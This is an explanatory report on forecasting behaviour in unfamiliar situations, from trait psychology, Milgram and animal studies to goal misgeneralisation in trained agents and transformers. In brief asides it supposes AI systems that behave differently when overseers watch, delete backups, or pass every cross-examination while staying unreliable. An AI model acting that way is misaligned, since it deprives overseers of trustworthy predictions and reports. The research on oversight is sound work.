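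In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Mischel used such findings to challenge the whole field. He coined the term "personality coefficient" for the correlation of 0.20 to 0.30 that researchers kept finding between a trait measured by questionnaire and behaviour measured in some other way. Mischel (2009) thought the book had upset people because he had questioned the field's assumptions as well as its methods.

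These correlations are small but still somewhat useful. In *Persons, behaviors and situations*, Funder (2009) notes that later writers raised the upper limit to 0.40, and that correlations of 0.30 to 0.40 give correct yes-or-no predictions 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That conversion assumes two yes-or-no variables, each evenly split. If the trait and the behaviour both follow bell curves, the trait predicts the correct side of the median for only about 60 to 63% of people. Funder also points out that some of the most famous demonstrations of the power of situations have effects of about the same size, so psychologists who knew only the situation could not predict behaviour much better.

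### Why averages are easier to forecast

The psychologist Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel that researchers should have been trying to predict average behaviour over many occasions instead of single pieces of behaviour. He argued that a single piece of behaviour is too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad trait, much as one exam question is a poor measure of mathematical ability.

A formula from 1910, named after the psychologists Spearman and Brown, gives the effect of averaging. Suppose that a fraction *r* of the variation in some behaviour on a single occasion comes from lasting differences between people, and the remaining 1 − *r* comes from whatever was peculiar to the occasion, such as a bad night's sleep. The correlation between two single occasions is then *r*. Averaging over *k* occasions leaves the lasting part as it was and divides the rest by *k*, so the correlation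 between two such averages is

R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With *r* = 0.3 and *k* = 10, this gives 3/3.7, or 0.81. Even Newcomb's *r* of 0.14 would give about 0.77 for averages over 21 situations. The same data can therefore show that people are erratic from one occasion to the next and that they differ reliably in the long run.

But averaging helps much less in forecasting a single act. On the same assumptions, the average of ten past occasions correlates with the eleventh at 0.3/√0.37, or about 0.49. Even with an unlimited record, the correlation rises only to √0.3, or about 0.55, which leaves 70% of the variation in single acts unexplained. An overseer can therefore use a good record to estimate how often a system will be rude to customers next month, but the record is much less useful for predicting whether the system will delete a backup tonight. The formula also assumes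 that future occasions resemble past ones.

Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, describes studies in which people carried a device for a few weeks and rated their own behaviour several times a day. A typical person's behaviour varied more between occasions than average behaviour varied between people. But people's averages for one week correlated with their averages for another at about 0.9, whereas earlier studies of single situations had found correlations of at most 0.3 to 0.4. Fleeson concluded that both sides of the debate were right, one about behaviour at a given moment and the other about trends over time.

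To test whether people behave consistently only because they go to the same lectures and bars every week, a later study brought 97 people into a laboratory for twenty hour-long sessions each and had observers rate their behaviour. Individuals varied a great deal from moment to moment, but the average and other features of each person's distribution of behaviour were still consistent, with correlations of about 0.8.

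*Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses* (Diener and Larsen, 1984) is one of the few of these studies that separated new situations from familiar ones. Diener and Larsen gave 42 students watches that went off at random moments, twice a day for six weeks, and collected 3,512 reports of what the students were feeling and doing. The students also rated each situation as typical or novel. The table compares the correlation between students' averages in the two kinds of situation with the estimated correlation between one novel moment and one typical moment.

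| What the student reported | Averages | Single moments (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with life | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Negative feelings | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Physical activity | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Cheerfulness | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Sociability | 0.15 | 0.01 |

A student's averages carried over to novel situations better than the trait debate might suggest. For physical activity, they carried over better than they did between being in company and being alone, where the correlation was 0.11. Novelty may therefore matter less than an everyday difference such as whether someone is alone. But behaviour was less steady within novel situations. Physical activity in the first and second halves of the study correlated at 0.46 in novel situations and 0.82 in typical ones, after a correction for unreliable measurement. Diener and Larsen warn that they had far fewer novel occasions to average. The situations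 an undergraduate calls novel during an ordinary term are also presumably quite mild.

They also found that students whose behaviour changed little between one pair of situations tended to change little between the others. So some people are easier to predict than others, and a forecaster can learn who they are.

### If this situation, then that behaviour

Mischel did not accept averaging as the answer, because it discards information about when a person behaves in a certain way. He imagined two people who are equally aggressive on average. One attacks people he has power over and is charming to people who have power over him, and the other does the reverse. Averaging hides this difference, which matters to anyone who works for one of them. It would also hide the fact that an AI system behaves differently when its overseers are watching.

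Mischel and Shoda (1995), in *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality*, describe a test of this idea at a summer camp for children aged 7 to 13. Observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours over six weeks and recorded how the child responded to five situations: being teased or threatened by a peer, approached in a friendly way by a peer, praised by an adult, warned by an adult, and punished by an adult. The researchers compared each child's behaviour with the average for that situation. This adjusted for the fact that all children are more aggressive when teased than when praised, and gave a profile of the situations in which each child was unusually aggressive or unusually mild.

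Children's profiles from one set of occasions correlated with their profiles from another set, on average, at 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for friendly or helpful talk. If each child just had a certain amount of aggressiveness, the ups and downs left in the profile would be noise, and the two profiles should not resemble each other. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than others after a warning from an adult and less aggressive than most when a peer made a friendly approach, a profile with a stability of 0.89. Child 28 was most aggressive when approached in a friendly way and unremarkable when warned, with a stability of 0.49.

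Funder is less impressed by if-then patterns. He cites a later study by Fournier and colleagues in which people's general tendencies had a stability of about 0.80 and their if-then patterns only about 0.30, the size of correlation Mischel had complained about in 1968. He also warns against making descriptions ever narrower. We might say that Mary is dominant at work but not at home, and then that at home she gives way about dinner but not about money. Each refinement fits her better but predicts less. Saying that someone dominates business meetings because she has a tendency to dominate business meetings is nearly circular, whereas inferring from her many friends that she will also like loud music is informative because it could easily be wrong.

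Predicting behaviour in a new situation then depends on how one sorts situations. A profile with an entry for "woodwork class" is no help in a place without woodwork. Mischel and Shoda tried to avoid this problem by asking children and staff to describe individual campers and collecting the conditions they attached to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". Teasing can happen anywhere, so an entry for teasing may apply in a place the observers never visited. The study did not test whether it does, because both sets of occasions came from the same camp in the same summer. Funder suggests that the ultimate test of an account of someone's personality is whether it predicts behaviour in new and unique situations.

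### Milgram's experiment as a failed forecast

In the best-known case of experts forecasting behaviour in an unfamiliar situation, the forecasts were badly wrong. Milgram (1963) told participants they were helping with a study of punishment and learning. Each sat at a machine with 30 switches, labelled from 15 to 450 volts, and had to give a "learner" in another room a stronger shock after every mistake. The shocks were fake and the learner was an actor. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards fell silent. Whenever a participant hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on.

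Milgram asked others in advance how many participants would give shocks all the way up to 450 volts. According to Simply Psychology's *Milgram Experiment*, psychology students at Yale predicted 1.2%. A group of psychiatrists predicted roughly one in a thousand. A results table in a Macmillan textbook shows that 26 of the 40 participants, or 65%, went to the end, and that none of the other 14 stopped before 300 volts. The Open University reports that members of the public also underestimated how far participants would go, expecting them to stop at around 140 volts when the actual average was 368.

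The psychiatrists' forecast of 0.1% for every participant has a Brier score of about 0.65, where lower is better. A forecast of 50% for everyone, which requires no knowledge of the participants, would have scored 0.25.

The forecasters misjudged which of two human tendencies was stronger, a mistake that had little to do with neurons. They had a reasonable description of people as unwilling to torture strangers, but it came from situations in which nobody in charge was urging them to. They also knew that people tend to do what someone in charge tells them, but they had never seen the two tendencies conflict so strongly. In other versions of the experiment, Milgram found that complete obedience fell to 30% when participants had to hold the learner's hand on a metal plate, and to zero when two experimenters gave contradictory orders. Obedience therefore varied with the situation in a fairly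 orderly way. Once the results were known, forecasting a similar study became easy. When Burger repeated the procedure in 2009, stopping everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons, 70% were prepared to go on past that point, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version.

The psychiatrists' failure may be somewhat smaller than it looks. Perry and colleagues (2020) found in Milgram's own records that participants who believed the shocks were real were more likely to refuse. Some of those who obeyed may have thought the shocks were fake and played along, and the psychiatrists had not been asked to predict what such people would do.

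Milgram's result also shows a limit of the correlations in the trait debate. Those correlations measure whether people keep their rank relative to one another, so they would not change if everyone became crueler by the same amount. The psychiatrists misjudged the level of obedience in the whole population. For someone overseeing an AI system, that kind of error is more serious than an error about rank, because a developer releases the same model to millions of users.

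### Centaur

Researchers can now also predict human choices with a language model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz and colleagues (2025) wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including more than ten million choices by about 60,000 participants. They trained an existing language model, Llama 3.1, to predict each choice and called the result Centaur. In all but one of the experiments they compared, Centaur predicted the choices of participants left out of the training better than the models psychologists had designed for those tasks.

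Binz and colleagues also altered the tasks, because new participants in a familiar experiment are not much of a new situation. One task in the training data had a story about spaceships searching for treasure, and the researchers replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. In another, people chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, and the researchers added a third machine. They also tested Centaur on logical reasoning problems, which the training data did not contain. Centaur still predicted people's answers better than Llama did without the extra training.

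Critics have tested Centaur on larger departures. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues gave it a test of short-term memory in which people recall about seven digits, and it recalled 256. *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* (2025) reports a test that replaced a task's instructions with an order to choose the same option every time. A person would have obeyed, but Centaur largely kept predicting the choices that participants had made under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the sequences of choices that do not depend on understanding the task.

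In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova and colleagues (2025) found that Centaur's behaviour departed systematically from people's when it produced a whole run of choices by itself. In the main tests, it had predicted each choice after reading that person's actual earlier choices. A forecaster who sees the true record after every step can predict the next step accurately and still be unable to say where a long run will end. An overseer who must decide before an AI system starts has no such record.

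Centaur also isn't a high-level description in this report's sense, because it has 70 billion parameters and gives no short account of why people choose as they do. It does show that one can predict a good deal of human choice without any information about neurons, if one has millions of earlier choices from similar tasks.

### How consistent animals are

Biologists who study individual animals measure repeatability, the share of the variation in a behaviour that comes from lasting differences between individuals. It corresponds to *r* in the Spearman–Brown formula. In *The repeatability of behaviour*, Bell, Hankison and Laskowski (2009) collected 759 estimates for species from insects to mammals and found an average of 0.37, which is near the upper end of Mischel's range for people. Estimates were higher when less time had passed between measurements.

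Repeatability varies widely around the average, even between behaviours in the same species. *Environmental heterogeneity and population differences in blue tits personality traits* reports repeatabilities from 0.26 to 0.75 in Corsican blue tits. It also reports that differences between the people measuring accounted for 27% of the variation in how close a person could get to a bird. In shore crabs, according to *Consistent individual differences in haemolymph density reflect risk propensity*, two trials correlated at 0.61 for exploring a new place but only 0.38 for taking risks.

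Averaging helps with animals as it does with people. *Age, but not hand preference, is related to personality traits* measured 22 behaviours in marmosets over two five-hour blocks of observation. Nineteen of the behaviours were repeatable, with a mean repeatability of 0.68. The mean across all 22 was 0.62, which is still far above the general average.

A dog's score on a personality test predicts its score on a repeat of that test better than its score on a different test meant to measure the same trait. *Personality Consistency in Dogs*, a meta-analysis, gives a correlation of 0.49 between two occasions in studies that repeated the identical test and 0.27 in studies that used a different method the second time. Squaring these figures shows that one test predicts 24% of the variation in the other when the method stays the same and 7% when it changes. A tester who only repeats the same test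 will overestimate how well the results carry over, and people who give trait questionnaires to language models run the same risk.

### Predicting a bird from what it needs

We can infer from repeatability that a bold bird will probably be bold again. Ecologists can sometimes predict how an animal they have never watched will behave if they know what it is trying to get and what its surroundings are like.

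When a bird feeds on insects in scattered trees, the insects left in a tree get harder to find the longer it stays, but flying to the next tree takes time. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov showed that the bird gathers food fastest if it leaves each tree when its rate of finding food there drops to its average rate for the whole trip, including flights. This result, the marginal value theorem, implies that birds should stay longer in each tree when the trees are farther apart.

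Suppose the amount of food a bird collects in a tree grows as √*t*, where *t* is the number of minutes it stays, and flying to the next tree takes *T* minutes. Its overall rate of collecting food is then proportional to √*t*/(*t* + *T*). Setting the derivative to zero gives *t* + *T* = 2*t*, so the rate is highest when *t* = *T*. If flights take four minutes, for example, the bird should stay in each tree for four minutes. The same calculation can be used to predict how long the bird will stay when trees are separated by distances it has never flown, and it requires no information about the bird's brain.

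Richard Cowie tested the idea in 1977 with great tits in an aviary. He hid pieces of mealworm in pots of sawdust on artificial trees, and simulated longer travel between pots by fitting lids that were harder to remove. The birds stayed longer at each pot when the lids were hard to remove, and their times were close to the predictions once he allowed for the energy they spent. The theorem is less accurate about exact times across many experiments. A review by Nonacs (2001) found that animals usually respond to travel time in the predicted direction but stay longer than predicted. One explanation is that an animal also has to avoid being eaten and keep track of how good each place is, while the calculation assumes a bird that cares only about food and already knows the averages. As with the chess program that falls into a trap beyond its search depth, the prediction fails where the description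 omits something that affects behavior.

### A goal or a habit

A rat that gets a food pellet when it presses a lever soon presses it often. It might press because it wants the pellet and has learned that pressing produces one, or the sight of the lever might have come to trigger pressing without any thought of the pellet. The first description ascribes a goal and a belief to the rat, as in Dennett's intentional stance, and the second ascribes a habit. Both predict the same behaviour during training.

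The experimenter can separate them by making the pellet unattractive. In *Instrumental responding following reinforcer devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats with two kinds of food, one that the rats earned by pressing a lever and one that they received regardless of what they did. Away from the lever, the experimenters then fed the rats and injected them with a drug that made them ill. Some rats got the drug after eating the earned food and others after eating the free food, until they refused the food paired with illness. The experimenters then gave the rats access to the lever again.

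A rat that presses the lever to get the pellet should press less once it dislikes the pellet. A rat that presses out of habit should carry on as before, because the link between seeing the lever and pressing it hasn't changed. The situation was new to the rats, since they had never faced this lever with a food they disliked. The lever delivered nothing during the test, because otherwise the rats could have learned that pressing now led to something nasty, and both descriptions would have predicted a decline. Rats that had turned against the earned food pressed less than those that had turned against the free food, so they had been pressing to get the pellet.

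Adams (1982) then found that the answer depends on how long the rats were trained. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed the lever less once the pellets made them ill, but rats that had earned 500 kept pressing. With more practice, pressing to get pellets had become a habit, and a longer record of good performance would not have revealed the change. An observer who generalised from the first group would have wrongly predicted that the second would also press less after the pellets made them ill.

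Neuroscientists have since found some of the brain mechanisms involved. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004) damaged the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region, in rats, and after long training these rats still responded to the loss of the pellet's value. The finding supports the view that goals and habits are different things inside the animal, as a realist about goals would expect. But the behavioural test came more than twenty years earlier, and neuroscientists knew from it what to look for.

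The amount of training does not reliably show whether a creature is following a goal or a habit. De Wit and colleagues (2018) tried in five experiments to produce habits in people through longer practice and failed each time. To tell which it is, someone still has to change the value of the outcome and watch what the creature does. This is partly encouraging for overseers, because a single well-chosen test can settle a question that thousands of ordinary trials leave open. But the test only works if somebody has thought of both descriptions beforehand.

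### What makes people and animals predictable

We predict other people partly by imagining how we would react ourselves. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioural scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers argue that humans can understand one another without inspecting neurons because they share a cognitive architecture, an evolutionary history and the experience of having a body. If I have burned my hand, I don't need a theory to know that you would pull yours away from something hot. An AI system shares none of these things with us. A language model often responds as a person would because it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but Centaur's feat with 256 digits shows that this resemblance can end abruptly.

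Natural selection also helps ecologists predict behavior. Great tits that fed inefficiently left fewer descendants, so ecologists have reason to expect the birds to feed efficiently even at distances nobody has tested. Training likewise selects for whatever earns a high score, but developers choose what to score, and a network may do well by following a rule they didn't intend. Developers also have only a few years' experience of what such selection tends to produce.

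Long acquaintance also helps us predict people. Someone who has worked with a colleague for ten years can average over thousands of occasions, and the colleague is still recognisably the same person after a holiday. A developer may replace a model within months, and a customer can change how it behaves by altering its instructions. One would have to measure how much of the earlier record still applies after such a change. AI systems also have an advantage here, because an overseer can put the same model through the same situation a thousand times from the same starting point, which a psychologist can't do with a person who remembers the first attempt.

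Much of our success at predicting people also comes from familiar situations, where they spend most of their time. We seldom have to predict what a friend would do as the absolute ruler of a country. When psychiatrists had to predict behavior in a situation nearly as far from daily life, they were wrong about most of the participants. Developers, by contrast, routinely give AI systems new tools and powers, and can copy one system into many jobs at once.

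Chater and Myers suggest treating AI systems as we treat each other, by asking for reasons, changing the assumptions and checking new answers against earlier ones. They point out that people's explanations of their own behaviour are often plausible stories made up afterwards, and that we cope with this by testing them. They concede that a capable system could pass every such check and still be unreliable in ways that matter. Cross-examination works on people partly because human memory makes it hard to keep up a false story, and this may not be as hard for a machine.

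## Small networks and agents whose rule can be checked

Psychologists could tell whether a rat was pursuing a goal or following a habit by making its food pellets unattractive. Researchers can set up similar tests for small artificial networks. They know which rules fit the training data because they made the data, and they can train the same network hundreds of times and record every activation. This makes small networks the easiest place to check whether a description predicts behaviour in a new situation.

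### The cheese in the corner

Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained agents, which were networks that chose moves in a simple video game from images of it. They used reinforcement learning, in which the game gives a numerical reward for success and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make rewarded moves more likely.

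In one game, a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The layout varied, but the cheese was always in the top-right corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" earned the same reward. When Langosco and colleagues then put the cheese in random places, the mouse was still good at finding its way through unfamiliar mazes, but it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

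Another agent was trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a level full of obstacles. When the coin was placed elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this failure much rarer. The obstacles had already varied between levels, but that didn't help the agent distinguish getting the coin from reaching the end. The mouse needed more variety in training, and kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

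Even "go to the end of the level" could mean that the agent was heading for the wall at the end or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there. They had trained the agent using a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead, and an actor, which learns to choose moves the critic rates highly. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so someone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop there.

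An agent that fails in a new situation may have the wrong goal or may have become incompetent. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues calculate how probable the agent's path is if it is pursuing some goal from a list of possible goals, and how probable it is if the agent is a "device" that follows some rule for moving without aiming at anything. They call the failure goal misgeneralisation when the reward is low and the first probability is higher. In a small grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a program that went to the place where its target used to be was goal-directed, and 0.07 for one that had memorised a single route and got stuck. This method makes Dennett's intentional stance measurable, although Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

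### What the network's insides added

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of these mice more closely in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. In its training mazes, the cheese was somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner, and the researchers wanted to know whether anyone could predict which.

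The researchers took about 5,000 mazes with a fork where the path to the cheese left the path to the corner. Always predicting "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model was right 82.4% of the time on mazes not used to fit it, making over a third fewer errors. It used the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the path length from the fork to the cheese. The straight-line distance mattered even after controlling for path length, so the network seemed more likely to pursue cheese that was close by in the image. The result is an if-then description, like the ones Mischel and Shoda gave of children at camp.

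Mini and colleagues then examined 128 grids of activations, called channels, about halfway through the network. In 11 of them, the activations marked the position of the cheese. The researchers overwrote these 11 channels with activations from another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising a single activation out of 32,768 often sent the mouse towards the matching part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself steered the mouse more effectively, so other parts of the network must also have been tracking it.

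Something inside the mouse tracks the cheese and affects where the mouse goes, which is about as much evidence as a realist about goals could want. But the 82.4% figure came entirely from distances that anyone could measure on a picture of the maze. The work on the 11 channels produced a way to change the mouse's course but did not forecast it.

### How much depends on the random seed

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which suggests that it had learned to seek yellow things of any shape.

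Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this description by training more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, a number that determined each network's randomly chosen starting parameters and training mazes. Most of the agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

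This happens because the agent receives colour as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow has high values in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line from either grid, and the seed determines which. An agent that relies on the green grid will respond to a green line much as it did to the yellow one. The description "it likes yellow" leaves out this arbitrary difference between agents. Given a choice between a red line and a green line on a plain black background, the agents split roughly evenly. An agent's preference in that test accounted for 56% of the variation in its preference between the yellow gem and the red line.

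Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line, again changing only the seed. Exactly one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. A forecaster who had studied the other 511 would have been wrong about that one. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained network's behaviour may no longer hold after retraining with a different seed.

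### Two rules for brackets

If identical training can produce different rules, an overseer would want to know which rule a network has learned before the difference matters. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to find this out in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by looking inside the networks while they handled familiar inputs.

They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of up to 40 brackets. Two rules fitted the training data. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones at any point when reading from the left. If o(*j*) and c(*j*) are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first *j* symbols of a string of length *n*, the rules are

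counting: o(*n*) = c(*n*)

nesting: o(*n*) = c(*n*), and o(*j*) ≥ c(*j*) for every *j*

Both rules accept "(())" and reject "()))". They differ on ")(", which the counting rule accepts because it has one bracket of each kind, and the nesting rule rejects because it starts by closing a bracket that was never opened. Li and colleagues kept all such strings out of the training data and used 1,000 of them as the new situation.

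The models had one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and different amounts of weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 models, with different starting parameters and different orders of the training data. All 270 models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly.

The models responded differently to the new strings. Sixty-six accepted every string, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of these had only one layer. The nesting rule requires rejecting every string, and 28 models rejected at least 90%, though only three rejected all of them. Many models, especially those with three layers, fell between these two groups, although Li and colleagues describe the models as clustering around distinct rules. Among models with the same settings, changing only the starting parameters or the data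 order could shift the share of rejected strings by more than 90 percentage points.

A group of 18 models followed neither rule on new strings. They accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They can't have used this shortcut on familiar strings, because it would have been right only about 75% of the time. It accepts every string that should be accepted, but also half of those that should be rejected.

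All 18 models had one layer and no weight decay. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut was left over from early in training, when it was better than nothing, and that the models had learned to override it on familiar strings but not on new ones. Other one-layer models seemed to pass through a similar phase before they settled on counting. If Li and colleagues are right, a network can contain a rule that has no visible effect in ordinary testing but takes over when the input changes.

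### Predicting the rule from attention

A transformer passes information between tokens through attention heads. At each token, a head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones, and draws more information from tokens with more weight. Li and colleagues looked at each string's end marker, where the model gives its answer, and recorded how each head divided its weight among the brackets.

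Li and colleagues reasoned that a model following the nesting rule would need to keep track of where the rule is broken. In "()))", the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones from the third symbol on, so the third and fourth positions are violations. A head tracks violations on a string if it gives every violation more weight than every other position, or if it gives every violation less. They called a head "hierarchical" if it did this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contained both violations and other positions.

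Hierarchical heads were a good sign that a model followed the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the new strings. However, only 68% of the models that rejected more than half had a hierarchical head.

These percentages come from the models in which Li and colleagues studied the pattern, so they also tested forecasts on held-out models. The table gives the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen model of another kind, which would be 0.5 for guessing. For the left-hand column, they fitted the forecasts on 150 models and tested them on the other 120. For the right-hand column, they held out every model with a particular combination of depth and weight decay.

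| Forecast based on | Held-out models, familiar settings | Held-out models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

In familiar settings, forecasts based only on how the developers had configured each model were more accurate than forecasts based on its internals, partly because one-layer models never learned nesting. In settings outside the fitted data, the configuration was almost useless, but patterns inside the network still helped. However, the hierarchical heads predicted slightly less well than five crude statistics, such as the largest weight and the share of weight on the last tenth of the string, none of which involve nesting. The internal activations clearly contained information about the rule, but the human interpretation of them added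 nothing measurable to the forecast.

### Parts that predict a rule without producing it

Most researchers would expect a head that predicts the nesting rule to help carry it out. Li and colleagues tested this with an ablation that forced every head to spread its attention weight evenly over all earlier tokens.

Most of the hierarchical heads were one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always gave more weight to positions with violations. Sign-matching heads did so only if the string ended in a violation, and otherwise favoured positions without violations. Every new string has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so it does not end in a violation, and a sign-matching head should favour the positions without violations.

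Ablation made models with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less, as one would expect if those heads helped to apply it. It made models with sign-matching heads follow the rule more, so these heads were suppressing nesting even though they were associated with it about as strongly as the other type. The results held when Li and colleagues ablated one head at a time, and when they replaced each head's attention pattern with its average instead of a uniform one.

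This reversal appeared when heads were sorted by their behaviour on new strings. When they were sorted by their behaviour on familiar strings, the only data an overseer would have, ablating either type tended to weaken the nesting rule. One reason is that a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings favoured violations on new ones. So the heads used for forecasting were not quite the same set as the heads found to suppress the rule. Still, a label that was correct for a head on familiar data was often wrong on new data.

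The ablation results did not carry over well either. Forcing attention to be even reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it changed many verdicts on new strings. The correlation between the two changes across models was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks have backup mechanisms that compensate for a missing part on familiar inputs but fail on unfamiliar ones. A developer who disables part of a network and sees no change in the usual tests may therefore be wrong to conclude that the part doesn't matter in new situations, which are the ones that most worry an overseer.

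Li and colleagues accept that the attention heads they identify may not be the mechanism behind the rule. Their stated aim is instrumentalist in the sense introduced earlier, since they want traces that predict the rule. But a correlation found across a set of models holds only as long as new models resemble that set. Knowing the cause would give more reason to trust the forecast for models that don't.

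### The same test on English questions

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used 79 larger transformers, each with six layers and about 19 million parameters, to turn English statements into questions. For example, a model had to change "My dog does like the ravens that do dance" to "Does my dog like the ravens that do dance?" A model could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules fit the training data because these were the same word in every training sentence.

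Two rules for turning a statement into a question give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Moving the main auxiliary gives the correct "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" All 79 models were perfect on familiar sentences, but on new ones some followed one rule and some the other.

This time Li and colleagues looked for a head in the first three layers that put more than 0.2 of its attention weight on the main auxiliary just before the question began. Fifty-nine models had such a head on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of those models, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule on new sentences, and 85% of the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head. Ablating the heads changed almost nothing, so here they neither supported nor suppressed the rule.

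The forecast was better than chance but not impressive. Predictions based on the head would have been right for about 72% of the models, compared with 67% for predicting the main-clause rule every time, since the percentages imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed that rule. But all 79 models had the same configuration and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so a forecaster had only the networks' internals to use.

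### One score per object

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, again studied agents in mazes, without looking inside the network. They asked whether a few numbers could summarise an agent's goals well enough to predict its choices, and whether they could predict those numbers from the agent's training.

Each of the 298 agents learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some had a second stage of training with a different object, and some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They ran 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects, which came in four colours and six shapes. The objects included green ones and two shapes that had never been a goal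 in training.

Nothing in the training required the agents to behave sensibly when they had a choice. An agent could have gone for crosses over rings, rings over diamonds, and diamonds over crosses. To test whether the choices were coherent, Brown and Young gave each object a single score *s* for each agent, and assumed that the chance of choosing object A over object B depends only on the difference between their scores:

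P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

This is the logistic function, which gives 0.5 for equal scores and 0.73 for scores of 2 and 1. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in the same way. For each agent, Brown and Young fitted the 24 scores on three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores correctly predicted the direction of 89.73% of the held-out choices, excluding near-ties.

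So 24 numbers gave most of the predictive accuracy of 276. This is a real pattern in Dennett's sense, and it means these agents behaved roughly as if they valued some objects more than others. The held-out pairs were not very new, though, because the forecaster had already seen the same agent choose between each of those objects and many others.

The scores also showed how the agents generalised from training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what Langosco and colleagues had found with their yellow line. Agents also kept old goals, so one trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds. If both goals were red, the agent valued red more but learned to value the second shape much less than it otherwise would have. This is similar to what psychologists call blocking, in which an animal that has learned that a light means food learns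 little about a tone later added to the light.

### Predicting the scores from the training history

In the work described so far, a forecaster had to watch an agent before predicting its behavior. Brown and Young's method, latent policy gradients, predicts the scores using only the list of objects the agent trained on. It replaces the real agent, which has 4.8 million parameters, with an imaginary one that has ten, and works out how training would change those ten.

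Let **w** be the ten numbers, and let **φ** be a list of ten ones and zeros that gives an object's colour and shape. The object's value to the imaginary agent is

*v* = **φ** · *S***w**

where *S* is a table of numbers that governs how quickly the agent learns to value each colour and shape, and how far learning about one spills over to another. With only one object in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*v*). During each stage of training, the method adjusts **w** in small steps to increase

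J = *p* + τ h(*p*), where h(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

The first term rewards the agent for reaching its goal. The second is largest when *p* is one half, so it stops the agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and τ sets how strongly. The slope of J with respect to *v* is (1 − τ*v*)*p*(1 − *p*), which is zero when *v* = 1/τ, so training has no further effect once *v* reaches that value. Any second stage starts from the first stage's final **w**. When there is a distractor, *p* is the chance of reaching the goal with both objects present.

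When training raises the value of the goal, it raises the value of any other object by a fraction of that amount. The fraction depends on how similar the two objects are and is determined by *S*. With Brown and Young's fitted numbers, a red cross starts at about −1.38, and training it as the goal raises it to 1.43, an increase of 2.82. A blue cross rises by 63% as much and ends at 0.57, while a red diamond rises by 29% as much and ends at −0.94. The logistic function then gives an 82% chance that the agent will choose the blue cross over the red diamond, although it has never faced that choice.

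The same reasoning explains the blocking effect. If an agent has already learned to value red, it starts training on red crosses closer to the stopping point, so it learns less about crosses.

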